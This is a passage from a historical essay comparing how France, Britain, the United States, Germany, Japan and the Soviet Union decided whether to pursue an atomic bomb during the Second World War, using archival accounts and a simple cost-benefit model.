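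On 16 June Allier arrived with orders from Dautry to take the heavy water to Bordeaux and then to England. The prison governor refused to release the cans without written authority, and Allier had to threaten him with a gun. Halban and Kowarski left at dawn the next day with their families in two cars, with Kowarski lying on top of the cans in the back of the second car. They reached Bordeaux shortly before midnight, and an official wrote them an order to continue their research in England. Kowarski remembered French staff officers carrying the family suitcases aboard the *Broompark*, a British coal ship. He thought the officers had a dim impression that the physicists "were carrying some kind of hope".

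The ship's British liaison officer, the Earl of Suffolk, had the cans of heavy water fixed to a float in case the *Broompark* sank. The ship sailed on the night of 18 June and reached Falmouth on the 21st. A mine had sunk the ship next to her, and when the Germans questioned Joliot-Curie, who had decided to stay in France, he told them that the heavy water had gone down with that ship. The uranium went to Morocco and stayed in a disused mine throughout the war, according to Europhysics News (2009).

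The stock was enough for an experiment but not for a reactor. Halban and Kowarski used it in Cambridge to show that a self-sustaining reaction would need three to six tons of heavy water. Waltham quotes the physicist Patrick Blackett's opinion that France would have achieved the first such reaction if the war had not intervened. That is possible but far from certain, because at just over a tonne a year, Norsk Hydro would have delivered about three tonnes by December 1942, when Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago.

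### A reactor programme with a bomb patent

In a report of February 1940, Kowarski told Dautry that a mass of uranium could act as a violent explosive, a source of intense heat or a source of motive power, depending on how well one controlled the reaction. This description suggests that a bomb is an uncontrolled reactor. The report did not mention fast neutrons or give the amount of uranium-235 a bomb would need. Kowarski wrote that enriching uranium would take a great deal of time and resources, and proposed concentrating on heavy water.

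Dautry may have wanted more work on a bomb. He told *Le Monde* on 15 August 1945, nine days after Hiroshima, that the government had asked Joliot-Curie to work less on energy and more on a bomb. By then, any minister might have wanted credit for such a request. If the government did ask, the laboratory's work did not change. Delime quotes Weart's judgement that the physicists saw their job as starting up an experimental power plant, after which there would be time to think about the bomb "Dautry wanted".

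The French team did come closer to a bomb in the spring of 1940. On 29 April it deposited three more sealed notes, about the possibility that a reactor would make a new element, later named plutonium, which might suit a bomb better than uranium. But when Halban and Kowarski summarised their results in London, they presented the new element as one of two ways to produce energy. They brought nothing comparable to the work on a bomb that Frisch and Peierls had already done in Britain.

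### Five channels compared

The table shows how the news passed from the first physicist who reached an official to the leader who could act on it. It leaves out Japan, where an army general commissioned the first study himself.

| | First messenger | Links in the chain | Who translated the science | Leader's response | Where time was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Joliot-Curie, autumn 1939 | Dautry, who kept prime minister Daladier informed | Joliot-Curie himself | Graphite, heavy water and 500,000 francs | In the laboratory, where nobody worked on a bomb design |
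| Britain | Thomson and Bragg, April 1939; Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Oliphant, Tizard, the MAUD Committee, then Cherwell | The MAUD Committee, then Cherwell | Churchill approved within three days of Cherwell's note | Before March 1940, when there was no estimate |
| United States | Fermi to the Navy, March 1939; Szilard and Einstein, August 1939 | Sachs, Roosevelt, then down to Briggs | Sachs, an economist | A committee within ten days | Below the president, in the committee |
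| Germany | Georg Joos to the education ministry and Paul Harteck to the army, April 1939 | Army Ordnance Office, later the armaments minister, Speer | Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, then Heisenberg | Speer continued the research but ordered no bomb, June 1942 | Between the army and the physicists, since neither raised the size of a bomb early on |
| Soviet Union | Vladimir Vernadsky, a geochemist, July 1940 | Deputy premier Bulganin, then the Academy of Sciences | The Academy's Uranium Commission | Stalin's government resumed research, September 1942 | In the scientists' own advice to wait, then in the German invasion |

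Britain decided slightly sooner than the United States, although Roosevelt heard the case in October 1939 and Churchill did not rule on the British project until August 1941. This is evidence against the view that early access to leaders decided the pace. The British chain was also among the longest, and it began with two enemy aliens. Cherwell's access to Churchill saved a few weeks at the end, but the MAUD Committee had needed about fifteen months to turn the memorandum into a plan, because that work required experiments that influence could not replace.

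German physicists' access to government was not obviously worse than that of their British counterparts. They reached two government departments within weeks of the French neutron count. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that the scientists never understood a bomb as Frisch and Peierls did, and that nobody asked them for an analysis to base a decision on. Easier access to Stalin in the spring of 1941 would mostly have brought him Khlopin's advice not to act.

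The US Navy offers a rough test of this view, because scientists reached it through the same channel while the evidence changed. In March 1939 it heard Fermi's cautious account and contributed $1,500. In April 1940 a group of physicists that included the Navy's adviser, Ross Gunn, agreed that uranium-235 was the key and that the next step was to separate it by the kilogram. On 1 July, according to AIP, the Navy agreed to provide $100,000 for research on separation, more than sixty times its first contribution. France had fallen in the meantime, which no doubt made the Navy readier to spend, but its own adviser could also now explain what the money was for.

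### What access could do

Access to leaders made a large difference to how quickly small requests were met. Dautry got the heavy water from Norway to Paris in 25 days, while the Uranium Committee took 122 days to hand over $6,000 for graphite. Both governments had accepted the scientists' case by then, so the difference in speed came mainly from who was pressing it. Joliot-Curie dealt directly with Dautry, the minister, and could go back to him when he needed something else, as he did for graphite, heavy water and later aluminium. An intermediary put Fermi and Szilard's case to the president once, and after that they depended largely on Briggs.

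The French and American requests also differed. Joliot-Curie could name the material he needed, the amount and the factory that had it. Einstein's letter asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, and Roosevelt promptly did so. In both countries the leader gave the scientists roughly what they asked for. The French asked for the means to build a reactor because that was the problem they understood, and a more powerful patron would only have helped them build it sooner.

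One defence of the access view is that France never had time to show where Dautry's support would lead. The German invasion ended the programme about eight months after he took it up, whereas Britain took about twenty months to get from the memorandum to Tube Alloys. With more time, Halban and Kowarski might have worked out how to use the new element in a bomb, and they would have had a minister ready to listen, but they had not yet made the calculation this required.

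Access to leaders should matter most when a good estimate exists but has not reached anyone who can act on it. This was the situation in Washington in the summer of 1941, after the British report had reached Briggs.

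## The question of whether a bomb could come in time for this war

Officials could have had an estimate, a capable colleague and a physicist who knew a minister, and still refused to start a bomb programme, although the explanations so far assume that governments without one lacked something of this kind. A bomb finished after the war could not help to win it, and a country at war has other uses for its steel, electricity and physicists. A reasonable official would therefore ask whether a bomb could be ready in time. The British government put almost exactly that question to the MAUD Committee, and military planners in Germany and Japan asked it too. If they answered it competently, most governments did not overlook the bomb's potential or act too slowly.

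In a history of the Manhattan Project, Wellerstein treats the German army's 1942 review as a judgement about resources and risk.

### Two uncertain quantities

The rule compares two quantities that nobody knows in advance: the time $T$ until a bomb is ready and the time $W$ until the war ends. The probability that the bomb comes first is $p = P(T < W)$, and building one is worthwhile if

$$p\,(V + rD) > C$$

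Here $V$ is the value of having a bomb during the war, and $r$ is the chance that the enemy will have one too. $D$ is the damage the enemy's bomb would do unless one's own bomb deterred its use. The cost, $C$, includes whatever the same workers and materials would otherwise have produced. Both benefits depend on $p$, since a bomb can deter the enemy only once it exists.

Suppose physicists in two countries give the same forecast: no chance of a bomb within a year, a 25% chance within three years and a 75% chance within four. Country A is in a long, undecided war, while country B expects to win soon.

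| The war lasts another | Chance that a bomb is ready by then | Probability, according to A | Probability, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 years | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| 4 years | 75% | 40% | 5% |

If the length of the war does not depend on the progress of the bomb, then

$$p_A = 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.40$$
$$p_B = 0.15 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.075$$

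If the cost is 1 in both countries, $V$ is 3, $D$ is 10 and $r$ is 20%, then $V + rD$ is 5. The expected benefit is 2.0 in country A, which is above the cost, and 0.375 in country B, which is below it. A should therefore build and B should stop, even though their physicists agree on everything.

Fear of a rival would not change B's answer. Even if B were certain that the enemy would have a bomb, B's expected benefit would be 0.075 × 13, or 0.975, just short of the cost. The size of the economy can matter more. If the plant took up three times as much of A's spare industry, the cost would be 3 and A should stop as well. This resembles the British position. According to Wellerstein, the scientists in Britain thought a bomb was feasible for the United States or Germany but very risky for their own country to attempt in wartime.

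### Japan's inquiry

Japan is the clearest test of the rule, because its navy asked a group of physicists whether a bomb could be ready during the war. The army had taken up the subject earlier. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, a former engineer, commissioned Suzuki's favourable report of October 1940. Suzuki already identified uranium supply as a crucial problem. Yasuda then approached Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading physicist, who had studied under Niels Bohr and built the first cyclotron outside the United States, at the RIKEN institute near Tokyo.

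The museum dates the army's formal authorisation to April 1941. Shapley (1978), in *Nuclear Weapons History*, writes that the scientists themselves proposed the research in September 1940 and began it that December with army support.

Nishina's project, known as Ni-Go, covered the theory of a bomb, uranium-235 separation, uranium hexafluoride production, the measurement of physical constants and isotope analysis. His team first concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not technically feasible. The army does not seem to have followed the physics closely. When Nishina's military liaison, a major general, heard that a uranium explosive would take 10 kilograms, he asked why they could not use 10 kilograms of conventional explosive. "That's nonsense," Nishina replied. The exchange is undated, but it suggests that the Japanese army had at some point heard a figure close to the MAUD Committee's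 11 kilograms. If so, Japan did not commit itself to building a bomb even with an estimate that implied an aircraft could carry one.

The navy ran a separate inquiry because the two services were on bad terms. Captain Yoji Ito of its Technical Research Institute convened a committee of physicists, including Nishina, which met between July 1942 and March 1943. Shapley, however, says it held ten sessions, beginning only in December. According to an unsigned article on the history site Weapons and Warfare, which draws on the historians Richard Rhodes and Walter Grunden, the committee had to decide whether nuclear weapons were possible and, if so, whether Japan had the resources to build them and could spare those resources during the war.

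The committee estimated that Japan would need ten years. According to the same article, it also expected the project to take half of Japan's copper production and a tenth of its electric power. Wellerstein puts the consumption of Oak Ridge, the main American separation site, at about 1% of the electricity produced in the United States. The two electricity figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but they give an idea of how much heavier the burden would have been for Japan.

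American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and the committee concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb. The members thought that neither the United States nor Germany, Japan's ally, could finish one during the war. Herbert York, an American nuclear weapons expert, recalled in Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan* that Nishina had expressed the same opinion about the United States. The committee disbanded, and Ito turned to radar.

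Its verdict may not have come from the estimates alone. A research team led by the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki found minutes of another navy council, which suggest that a strong objection from the elderly physicist Hantaro Nagaoka influenced the result. The team's summary appears in KAKEN's *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia*.

The committee was almost certainly right about Japan, but it was wrong about the United States, which bombed Hiroshima 29 months after the committee disbanded. This mistake probably did not affect its advice, because a Japanese bomb that took ten years to build would have come too late to deter an enemy that needed only three. But the mistake left the government unprepared. According to one account that Shapley cites, officials called Nishina in on the morning after Hiroshima to ask whether it had been an atomic bomb and whether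 Japan could build its own within six months.

### Why the Japanese research continued

Japanese work on a bomb continued after March 1943 despite the rule. The army went on paying for Nishina's research. Another branch of the navy, the Fleet Administration Center, was already supporting a project under Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto, and gave it a further 600,000 yen in 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bunsaku Arakatsu* reports that Arakatsu had doubted from the start that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. According to the Weapons and Warfare article, rumours of German and American work reached the army soon after the navy's verdict, and the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, then called for faster progress.

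The scientists had reasons of their own to continue. Some historians think that Nishina used the army's interest in weapons to fund his cyclotrons. Arakatsu said after the war that he had wanted to keep young scientists from being sent to the front. Shapley is sceptical of these explanations because the scientists kept the work going at several points when they could easily have let it end.

The work remained small. One physicist recalled "promises of generous funding" after Pearl Harbor, but few of the promised resources arrived. Masa Takeuchi, who built the thermal diffusion apparatus in Nishina's laboratory, had to start from scratch because nobody had assigned him the colleague who had already tried the method. He spent 18 months on a task that American physicists could complete in weeks. An air raid in April 1945 wrecked the apparatus, and Nishina declared the project over that June,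 according to the Nuclear Museum.

The supply of uranium limited Japan even more. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2007) reports that Japan obtained only about 500 kilograms of uranium during the war. That much natural uranium contains about 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a tenth of the critical mass of a bare sphere. Japan could not have made a uranium bomb from this stock even if it had separated all the uranium-235.

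The Japanese case therefore supports the rule as an explanation of commitment. The rule does not explain why the state kept funding research, but research cost so little that officials could justify it without expecting a bomb. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center puts Japan's spending at 1/400 of the American total, which comes to about $5 million.

### Forecasts in five countries

The last column of the table gives the time from each forecast to the German surrender in May 1945 or, for the United States and Japan, to the Japanese surrender in August.

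| Country and date | Forecast for a bomb | Expected length of the war | Decision | Time the war had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 1941 | End of 1943 | No figure | Tube Alloys, November 1941; full-scale plants left to America in 1942 | 46 months |
| United States, June 1942 | 1944 | No figure | Crash programme recommended | 38 months |
| United States, December 1942 | Six bombs by the first half of 1945 | No figure | $400 million for plants and reactors | 32 months |
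| Germany, early 1942 | Too late to matter | Short, ending in victory | Small reactor programme | About 39 months |
| Soviet Union, April 1941 | No date; a more or less distant prospect | Not yet at war | No action on the estimate | 49 months |
| Japan, March 1943 | Ten years for Japan; after the war for anyone else | Short in 1941, longer by 1943 | Navy institute withdrew; army research continued | 29 months |

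The expected length of the war is the weakest part of the comparison. The MAUD Committee and the American planners estimated when a bomb would be ready but apparently not when the war would end, so it is hard to show that they compared the two dates, as the rule requires. The Soviet case is weaker still, because Khlopin did not even estimate when a bomb would be ready.

Governments' decisions matched their forecasts fairly well. Britain and the United States expected a bomb within about two or three years and went ahead, although Britain moved the expensive part of the work abroad. German planners expected the war to end before a bomb was ready, and the Japanese navy's experts expected one to take a decade.

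### The American exception

Wellerstein concludes from this pattern that historians should ask why the United States began a crash programme, rather than why other governments followed the normal course and declined to build a bomb. No country has since gone from the start of a production programme to a weapon as quickly as the United States did between 1942 and 1945. The programme also spent far more than the earlier research. The NDRC had approved $300,000 by November 1941, which is about what the US Army spent on the project every three hours in 1944, when its spending averaged $2.5 million a day.

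The United States could easily have refused as well. In 1941 James Conant, who helped Bush run war research, wanted to shelve uranium work until the war ended. Wellerstein attributes the change partly to British advocacy and partly to a sincere belief that Germany might be ahead. He also notes that few people took part in the decision. Bush brought the proposals to Roosevelt, who approved them, apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a more ordinary process could well have delayed or prevented the project.

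The American forecasts were also too optimistic. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview*, Wellerstein notes the irony that American scientists rightly thought a bomb would be extremely hard to make, but were persuaded to try by a British report that understated the difficulty. Bush's estimate of $400 million was a fifth of the eventual cost. In the worked example, a fivefold increase in cost would change country A's decision from building to stopping. The first bomb took 34 months from September 1942, and the war ended a month later.

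Wellerstein's argument about the scale of the American programme is persuasive, but he probably makes the decision look more isolated than it was. Britain had decided to go ahead in 1941, with much less money and a similar forecast. Both countries faced a long war whose outcome was still open, which is the situation in which the rule most favours building a bomb. A country that expects to win soon sees no need for one, and a country that is losing badly may lack the time and the factories to build it.

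### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on a forecast of how long the war will last, which generals could get as wrong as physicists got cross sections. German planners in early 1942 expected an early victory, but the war in Europe lasted another 39 months, longer than the Americans needed to build a bomb. One of the reasons for refusing was therefore false, although this does not show that Germany could have built a bomb, since it had fewer resources and came under heavy bombing. Views also differed within the Japanese government. The planners of Pearl Harbor assumed a short war, while Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, warned that he had no confidence in victory if the fighting went on for two or three years.

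The time needed to build a bomb depended on how much a government spent. A government that expected a bomb to come too late for the war would fund only a small laboratory programme, which would not produce one in time. The slow progress of such a programme is therefore poor evidence that the original forecast was right.

The most serious omission is the value of the weapon after the war. If $S$ stands for that value, the condition becomes

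$$p\,(V + rD) + S > C$$

In the example, country B would build the bomb for any $S$ above 0.625, even though it expects the war to end long before the bomb is ready. The MAUD Committee argued at the time that no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon, even if the war ended first. One of the Japanese scientists later described the bomb as something to have "if not for this war then in time for the next one".

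In August 1945, as the fighting was ending, the Soviet Union committed itself to building a bomb. A government thinking only about that war would have had no reason to do so.

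## The Soviet Union, and the view that states moved when rivals did

Soviet physicists had been writing to officials about uranium weapons since 1940, but the government did not set up a crash programme to build a bomb until 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States used one on Hiroshima. This suggests that leaders discount what their own scientists tell them until they learn that a rival is working on the same thing.

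News of a rival's project could give a government two reasons to act. It is evidence that the weapon is possible, because another state's experts have studied the problem and thought it worth paying for. It is also a threat, because the rival may finish first. In the rule about building a bomb in time for the war, the evidence raises $p$, the estimated chance of success, and the threat raises $r$, the chance that the enemy will have a bomb too. News of an ally's project should therefore raise only $p$, and until 1945 most of what Moscow learned was about its allies.

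### The Uranium Commission and its sceptics

The Soviet Union had about a hundred researchers in nuclear physics by 1940. In July of that year the Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission under Vitaly Khlopin, with Vladimir Vernadsky and Abram Ioffe, the director of a large physics institute in Leningrad, as his deputies. *Атомная эра* (The Atomic Era), a history based on the Academy's archive, reproduces the commission's plan of October 1940. Scientists were to study how uranium and thorium split, find out whether a chain reaction could develop in natural uranium, devise ways of separating the isotopes, prepare volatile uranium compounds and look for rich ores. The plan did not include calculating how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

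Two Leningrad theorists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated the critical mass anyway. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that they used the formula Peierls had published in 1939 and got 10 kilograms. The German invasion prevented their manuscript from being published.

A bomb explodes only if its pieces of uranium come together about as fast as the neutrons multiply, and in 1940 Zeldovich and Khariton thought this hardly feasible. Most Soviet physicists also doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235. Ioffe told the Academy's leadership only that a technical use of uranium could not be ruled out.

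### The Kharkov proposals

In October 1940 Viktor Maslov and V. S. Shpinel, two physicists in Kharkov, sent the defence commissariat's inventions bureau a secret application on the use of uranium as an explosive and a poison. They proposed dividing the uranium among chambers with walls that absorbed neutrons, so that no single portion could explode. An ordinary explosive would then destroy the walls. They and their colleague Fritz Lange also submitted designs for centrifuges that would separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas.

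The bomb would probably not have worked. G. A. Goncharov and L. D. Ryabev, who wrote a history of the first Soviet bomb, objected that no material could make such walls both compact and able to block neutrons. Shpinel (2002), in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev*, replied that the walls did not have to stop every neutron, and that nobody could judge the design without knowing the critical mass.

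Among the reviewers, the defence commissariat's chemistry institute questioned whether a nuclear explosion was possible at all. The Uranium Commission had liked one of the centrifuges, but in April 1941 Khlopin wrote in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* that neither of the two designs he reviewed could yet separate enough uranium for practical work.

Maslov had already bypassed the reviewers by writing to Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) wrote that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could release as much energy as the great dam on the Dnieper would produce in 25 years. He added that uranium would give aircraft an almost unlimited range and would very probably make an explosive of unheard-of power. He asked for a special laboratory where physicists could work with engineers,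 chemists and military experts.

Maslov gave Timoshenko no estimate of cost or date. Unlike Frisch and Peierls, he also gave no critical mass and did not warn that another country might be building a bomb. His letter led to no decision. The defence ministry granted certificates for the inventions in December 1946, four years after Maslov died of war wounds.

Shpinel argues that Soviet work on a weapon could have begun two years earlier if officials had accepted the proposals. It could have, but the invasion would almost certainly have interrupted the work within months, as it did the rest of Soviet nuclear research.

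This episode only partly fits the view. Soviet officials ignored Maslov, but they had sent his invention to the country's leading experts, and they trusted those experts' advice against it over the claims of two junior scientists.

### The invasion and the reports from London

On 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded, the builders of a large new cyclotron in Leningrad finished their work. Ioffe's institute soon moved east to Kazan. Igor Kurchatov, who led its nuclear research, went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines, and by late October his team had demagnetised more than 50 vessels. Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for military science, headed a new council of scientists, but at first the council did not take up uranium.

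Zhang (2023) writes in *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия*, a study of Soviet atomic espionage, that Moscow asked its agents in the autumn of 1940 to look into British and American nuclear work. Between July and early October 1941, they sent reports from London on the British uranium committee's meetings, its estimates of critical mass and explosive power, and the decision to build a plant. According to Holloway, the MAUD report itself reached Moscow in October through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union.

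The reports went to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. One of his officers, V. A. Kravchenko, proposed a commission of leading physicists to consider the military use of nuclear energy, but Beria did not act. Holloway's explanation is that the German army was advancing on Moscow and that Beria thought the British spies' material was too good, and so suspected them of feeding him disinformation. Zhang writes instead that Beria feared trouble between the Soviet Union and Britain. The German advance is reason enough for doing nothing in October 1941, but it does not explain why the reports were still unused the following summer. Beria's suspicion of his sources explains that better.

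In March 1942 Beria prepared a report for Stalin on foreign nuclear work, but Zhang found that he did not send it until 6 October. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. If Zhang's date is right, Beria had written the report by then but not sent it.

Kurchatov was the first nuclear physicist to assess the material, in the autumn of 1942. So for about a year, Soviet physicists had their own figure of 10 kilograms, the secret police had the British figure of 11, and nobody compared them. The agreement between the two figures would have been good evidence that both calculations were roughly right.

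### Flyorov and the missing papers

Military intelligence, a separate service from Beria's, did consult the scientists. In May 1942 it asked the Academy whether nuclear energy had any realistic practical use. Khlopin replied that a military use during the present war was very unlikely. He added that foreign publications on the subject had almost stopped in the past year, and that this was the only reason to think other countries considered the work important and were doing it in secret. He asked military intelligence to share anything it learned with the Academy.

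Georgy Flyorov, a former student of Kurchatov's training as an air force engineer, noticed the same gap in the journals and drew a much stronger conclusion. Late in 1941 he had already obtained leave to speak in Kazan about the military use of nuclear energy. One listener remembered his case as "very serious and well-grounded", but Ioffe and most of the others were reserved. Flyorov then sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. In 1942 he also wrote to Kaftanov, to Stalin's secretary and to Stalin.

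Flyorov argued that nuclear papers had disappeared from Western journals because Western physicists were secretly working on a weapon. In his letter to Stalin, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin read the letter.

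Missing papers are evidence of a bomb project only to the extent that they are more likely with one than without one. American physicists had begun withholding results in the spring of 1940, when their government had no bomb project. Physicists who move to radar work also stop publishing on fission. Flyorov was right in 1942, but early in 1941 he could have made the same argument about the United States and been wrong. Khlopin's reading that foreign governments took the subject seriously was about as much as the journals alone could support.

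### Order 2352

Kaftanov brought the physicists' warnings and the intelligence together. According to Zhang, in the spring of 1942 Kaftanov obtained a captured German general's notebook from military intelligence, found to contain calculations about an atomic bomb, and passed the information to Stalin. In August military intelligence sent Kaftanov its material on foreign nuclear work. He later recalled that these papers and a letter from Flyorov had led him to approach Ioffe, who agreed to sign a joint appeal for a nuclear weapons research centre. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy on the State Committee of Defence (the wartime cabinet), supported them. Stalin received the draft order on 27 September and approved it the next day.

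The order went mainly to the Academy. The table below compares the tasks set by the State Committee of Defence with the progress reported to Molotov in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (1943).

| Task | Deadline | Position in February 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear laboratory at the Academy | None | Open in Kazan, under Kurchatov |
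| Thermal diffusion apparatus for uranium-235 | 1 January 1943 | Design only; apparatus expected by the end of February |
| Enough uranium-235 for physical research | 1 March 1943 | No practical work yet; deadline out of reach |
| Experiments on splitting uranium-235 | 1 April 1943 | Waiting for the uranium-235 |
| Design for a laboratory centrifuge | 20 October 1942 | Complete in mid-December |
| Construction of the centrifuge | 1 January 1943 | Not before March |
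| Metals and two lathes for the Academy | 1 November 1942 | Nothing allocated, because the Academy had not sent its specifications |

On 11 February the State Committee of Defence put Kurchatov in charge of the research, allowed part of the laboratory to move to Moscow, and extended the deadline for the feasibility report from April to 5 July.

This was still exploratory support, not commitment. The closest the government came to an industrial measure was a separate order in November 1942 to mine and process uranium ore. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments among Kurchatov's starting resources. The uranium contained about 140 grams of uranium-235.

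Kapitsa, a leading physicist, told Molotov that the atomic bomb was a weapon for the future, not for this war, much as Khlopin had told military intelligence. The government did not consult Khlopin about the order, although he chaired the Uranium Commission, and his memorandum of January 1943 suggests that he resented it. In March 1943 Vernadsky was still asking for the commission to resume work, unaware that Kurchatov's laboratory existed.

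### Letters or spies

Historians disagree about whether the scientists' letters or the spies did more to bring about the order. Zhang thinks the project would have started much later if Kaftanov and Molotov had not learned of foreign work through intelligence. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's new interest to secret reports. *Атомная эра* partly credits Flyorov and Ioffe, and Kovalchuk and colleagues credit scientists and intelligence officers together. These last two accounts come from the Academy and the Kurchatov Institute, which have some interest in crediting scientists.

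Beria probably deserves little of the credit, because his report reached Stalin eight days after the order, although Zhang suspects that the secret police had told Molotov something earlier. The other likely influences are military intelligence, the German notebook and Flyorov's letters, all of which brought Kaftanov much the same news, that other countries were working on a bomb. The view that governments moved when their rivals did is therefore plausible whether the letters or the spies mattered more.

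Ioffe's change of mind is the best evidence for the view that states moved when rivals did. He heard Flyorov explain the physics in Kazan late in 1941 and did nothing. In 1942 he signed the appeal after Kaftanov came to him with news of foreign work. The war had not become any easier, since the Germans were then fighting in Stalingrad. Kaftanov's power as an official no doubt helped, but Kaftanov himself was responding to reports about other countries.

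However, news of rivals' work led the Soviet government only to set up a laboratory. Kurchatov concluded from the British material that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and in November 1942 he urged Molotov to expand the work greatly. To use the intelligence without revealing it, he suggested promising lines of research to his colleagues as if they were his own ideas. His laboratory had only about 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. In September 1944 he told Beria that he had studied some 3,000 pages of new material on the enormous foreign effort, and that the Soviet position remained "completely unsatisfactory".

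In a summary of Holloway's research, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people, which would still have left the project at laboratory scale. The crash programme began 46 months after the MAUD report reached Moscow.

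The delay makes more sense if feasibility and threat are considered separately. British and American work suggested that a bomb was possible, but it did not directly threaten Moscow because both countries were Soviet allies. A German bomb was a threat, but a less urgent one than German tanks. Hiroshima removed the doubt about feasibility just as the wartime alliance was losing its purpose. The Soviet case therefore supports a weaker version of the view, in which news of foreign research led a state to begin its own, but the state committed to building a bomb only after another had used one.

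### The German bomb that the Allies feared

In Britain and the United States, fear of a rival came earlier and probably did more to speed up the work. Frisch and Peierls, Einstein and Cherwell all cited a possible German bomb as a reason to act, but none of them knew how large the German project was.

The first British attempt to find out went badly. In AIP's *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, Peierls recalls suggesting through an intermediary that British intelligence track the movements of certain German physicists, starting with Werner Heisenberg. The officials replied that it was odd that he mentioned Heisenberg, who had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and, according to their records, had not left Britain. Peierls was horrified and decided to gather intelligence himself from publications.

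In 1941 and 1942 Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, his colleague in Birmingham, surveyed the German physics literature. Every semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at each German university. Peierls thought these lists were hard to fake, because people in a university town would notice if a listed professor was not there. Almost all the physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because so many physicists had left for war work.

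Heisenberg was among the exceptions. He was not lecturing, and a student at his university, Leipzig, had thanked another professor for help on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". He also noted who was writing summaries of papers on isotope separation, and used such clues to list the people who were probably involved. His main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

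This was good evidence against a large project that employed most of Germany's physicists. It was much weaker evidence against a small group designing a bomb, since two people had written the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. It also could not show whether engineers were building a separation plant, because they would not appear in lists of physics lectures. A list from one semester could not rule out a crash programme in the next.

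But the Allies also learned that Germany was accumulating heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction. That inference was sound, but it showed only that Germany wanted a reactor, which could have been for power, plutonium or research. General Groves still had only hints of this kind in the autumn of 1943, when he created the Alsos Mission, a unit to follow the Allied armies into Europe and look for the German project.

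The surveys did not slow the Allied work, with good reason. In the invented example of country A, which has a 40% chance of finishing a bomb during the war, the expected benefit of building is $0.4 \times (3 + 10r)$, where $r$ is the chance of an enemy bomb, and the cost is 1. Suppose a survey of journals persuades A to lower $r$ from 20% to 5%. The benefit falls from 2.0 to 1.4, still above the cost. Even if $r$ were zero, the benefit would be 1.2. Peierls would have needed far better evidence to justify stopping, and Britain and the United States had other reasons to want the weapon.

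The two countries were therefore responding to a belief about the scale of Germany's work that turned out to be wrong. Fuchs, a Soviet agent and Peierls's colleague, helped to spread the same belief. According to Zhang, he warned Moscow at the end of 1941 that the Americans had started an atomic project and that Germany might be able to do the same.

### Why Germany felt no such pressure

German officials had no comparable fear of an Allied bomb. The physicist Walter Gerlach was interned with other German scientists at Farm Hall in England, where hidden microphones recorded their conversations. On 4 August 1945, two days before Hiroshima, he told the others that a British officer had asked what they had known about uranium work in enemy countries. Gerlach said he had answered, "Absolutely nothing" (quoted in Wellerstein, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, 2013). Heisenberg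 later recalled that in July 1944 a senior SS official had asked him about a bomb, but Wellerstein cannot tell whether intelligence or rumour prompted the question.

Popp and colleagues write that German intelligence apparently had no idea of the scale of Oak Ridge, where one contractor interviewed some 400,000 people for construction jobs. Germany could have learned something of the Allied work much earlier from public sources. A German physicist who followed the American journals could have noticed the same silence that Flyorov did, and Peierls's method would have shown that physicists were missing from universities all over Britain and the United States.

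It is less certain that this would have changed German policy. The Japanese navy's experts drew the right conclusion from the missing papers and disbanded anyway. A warning might also have come too late. Popp and colleagues think Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, more than a year before Britain or the United States resolved to build one.

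## What moved Washington in 1941

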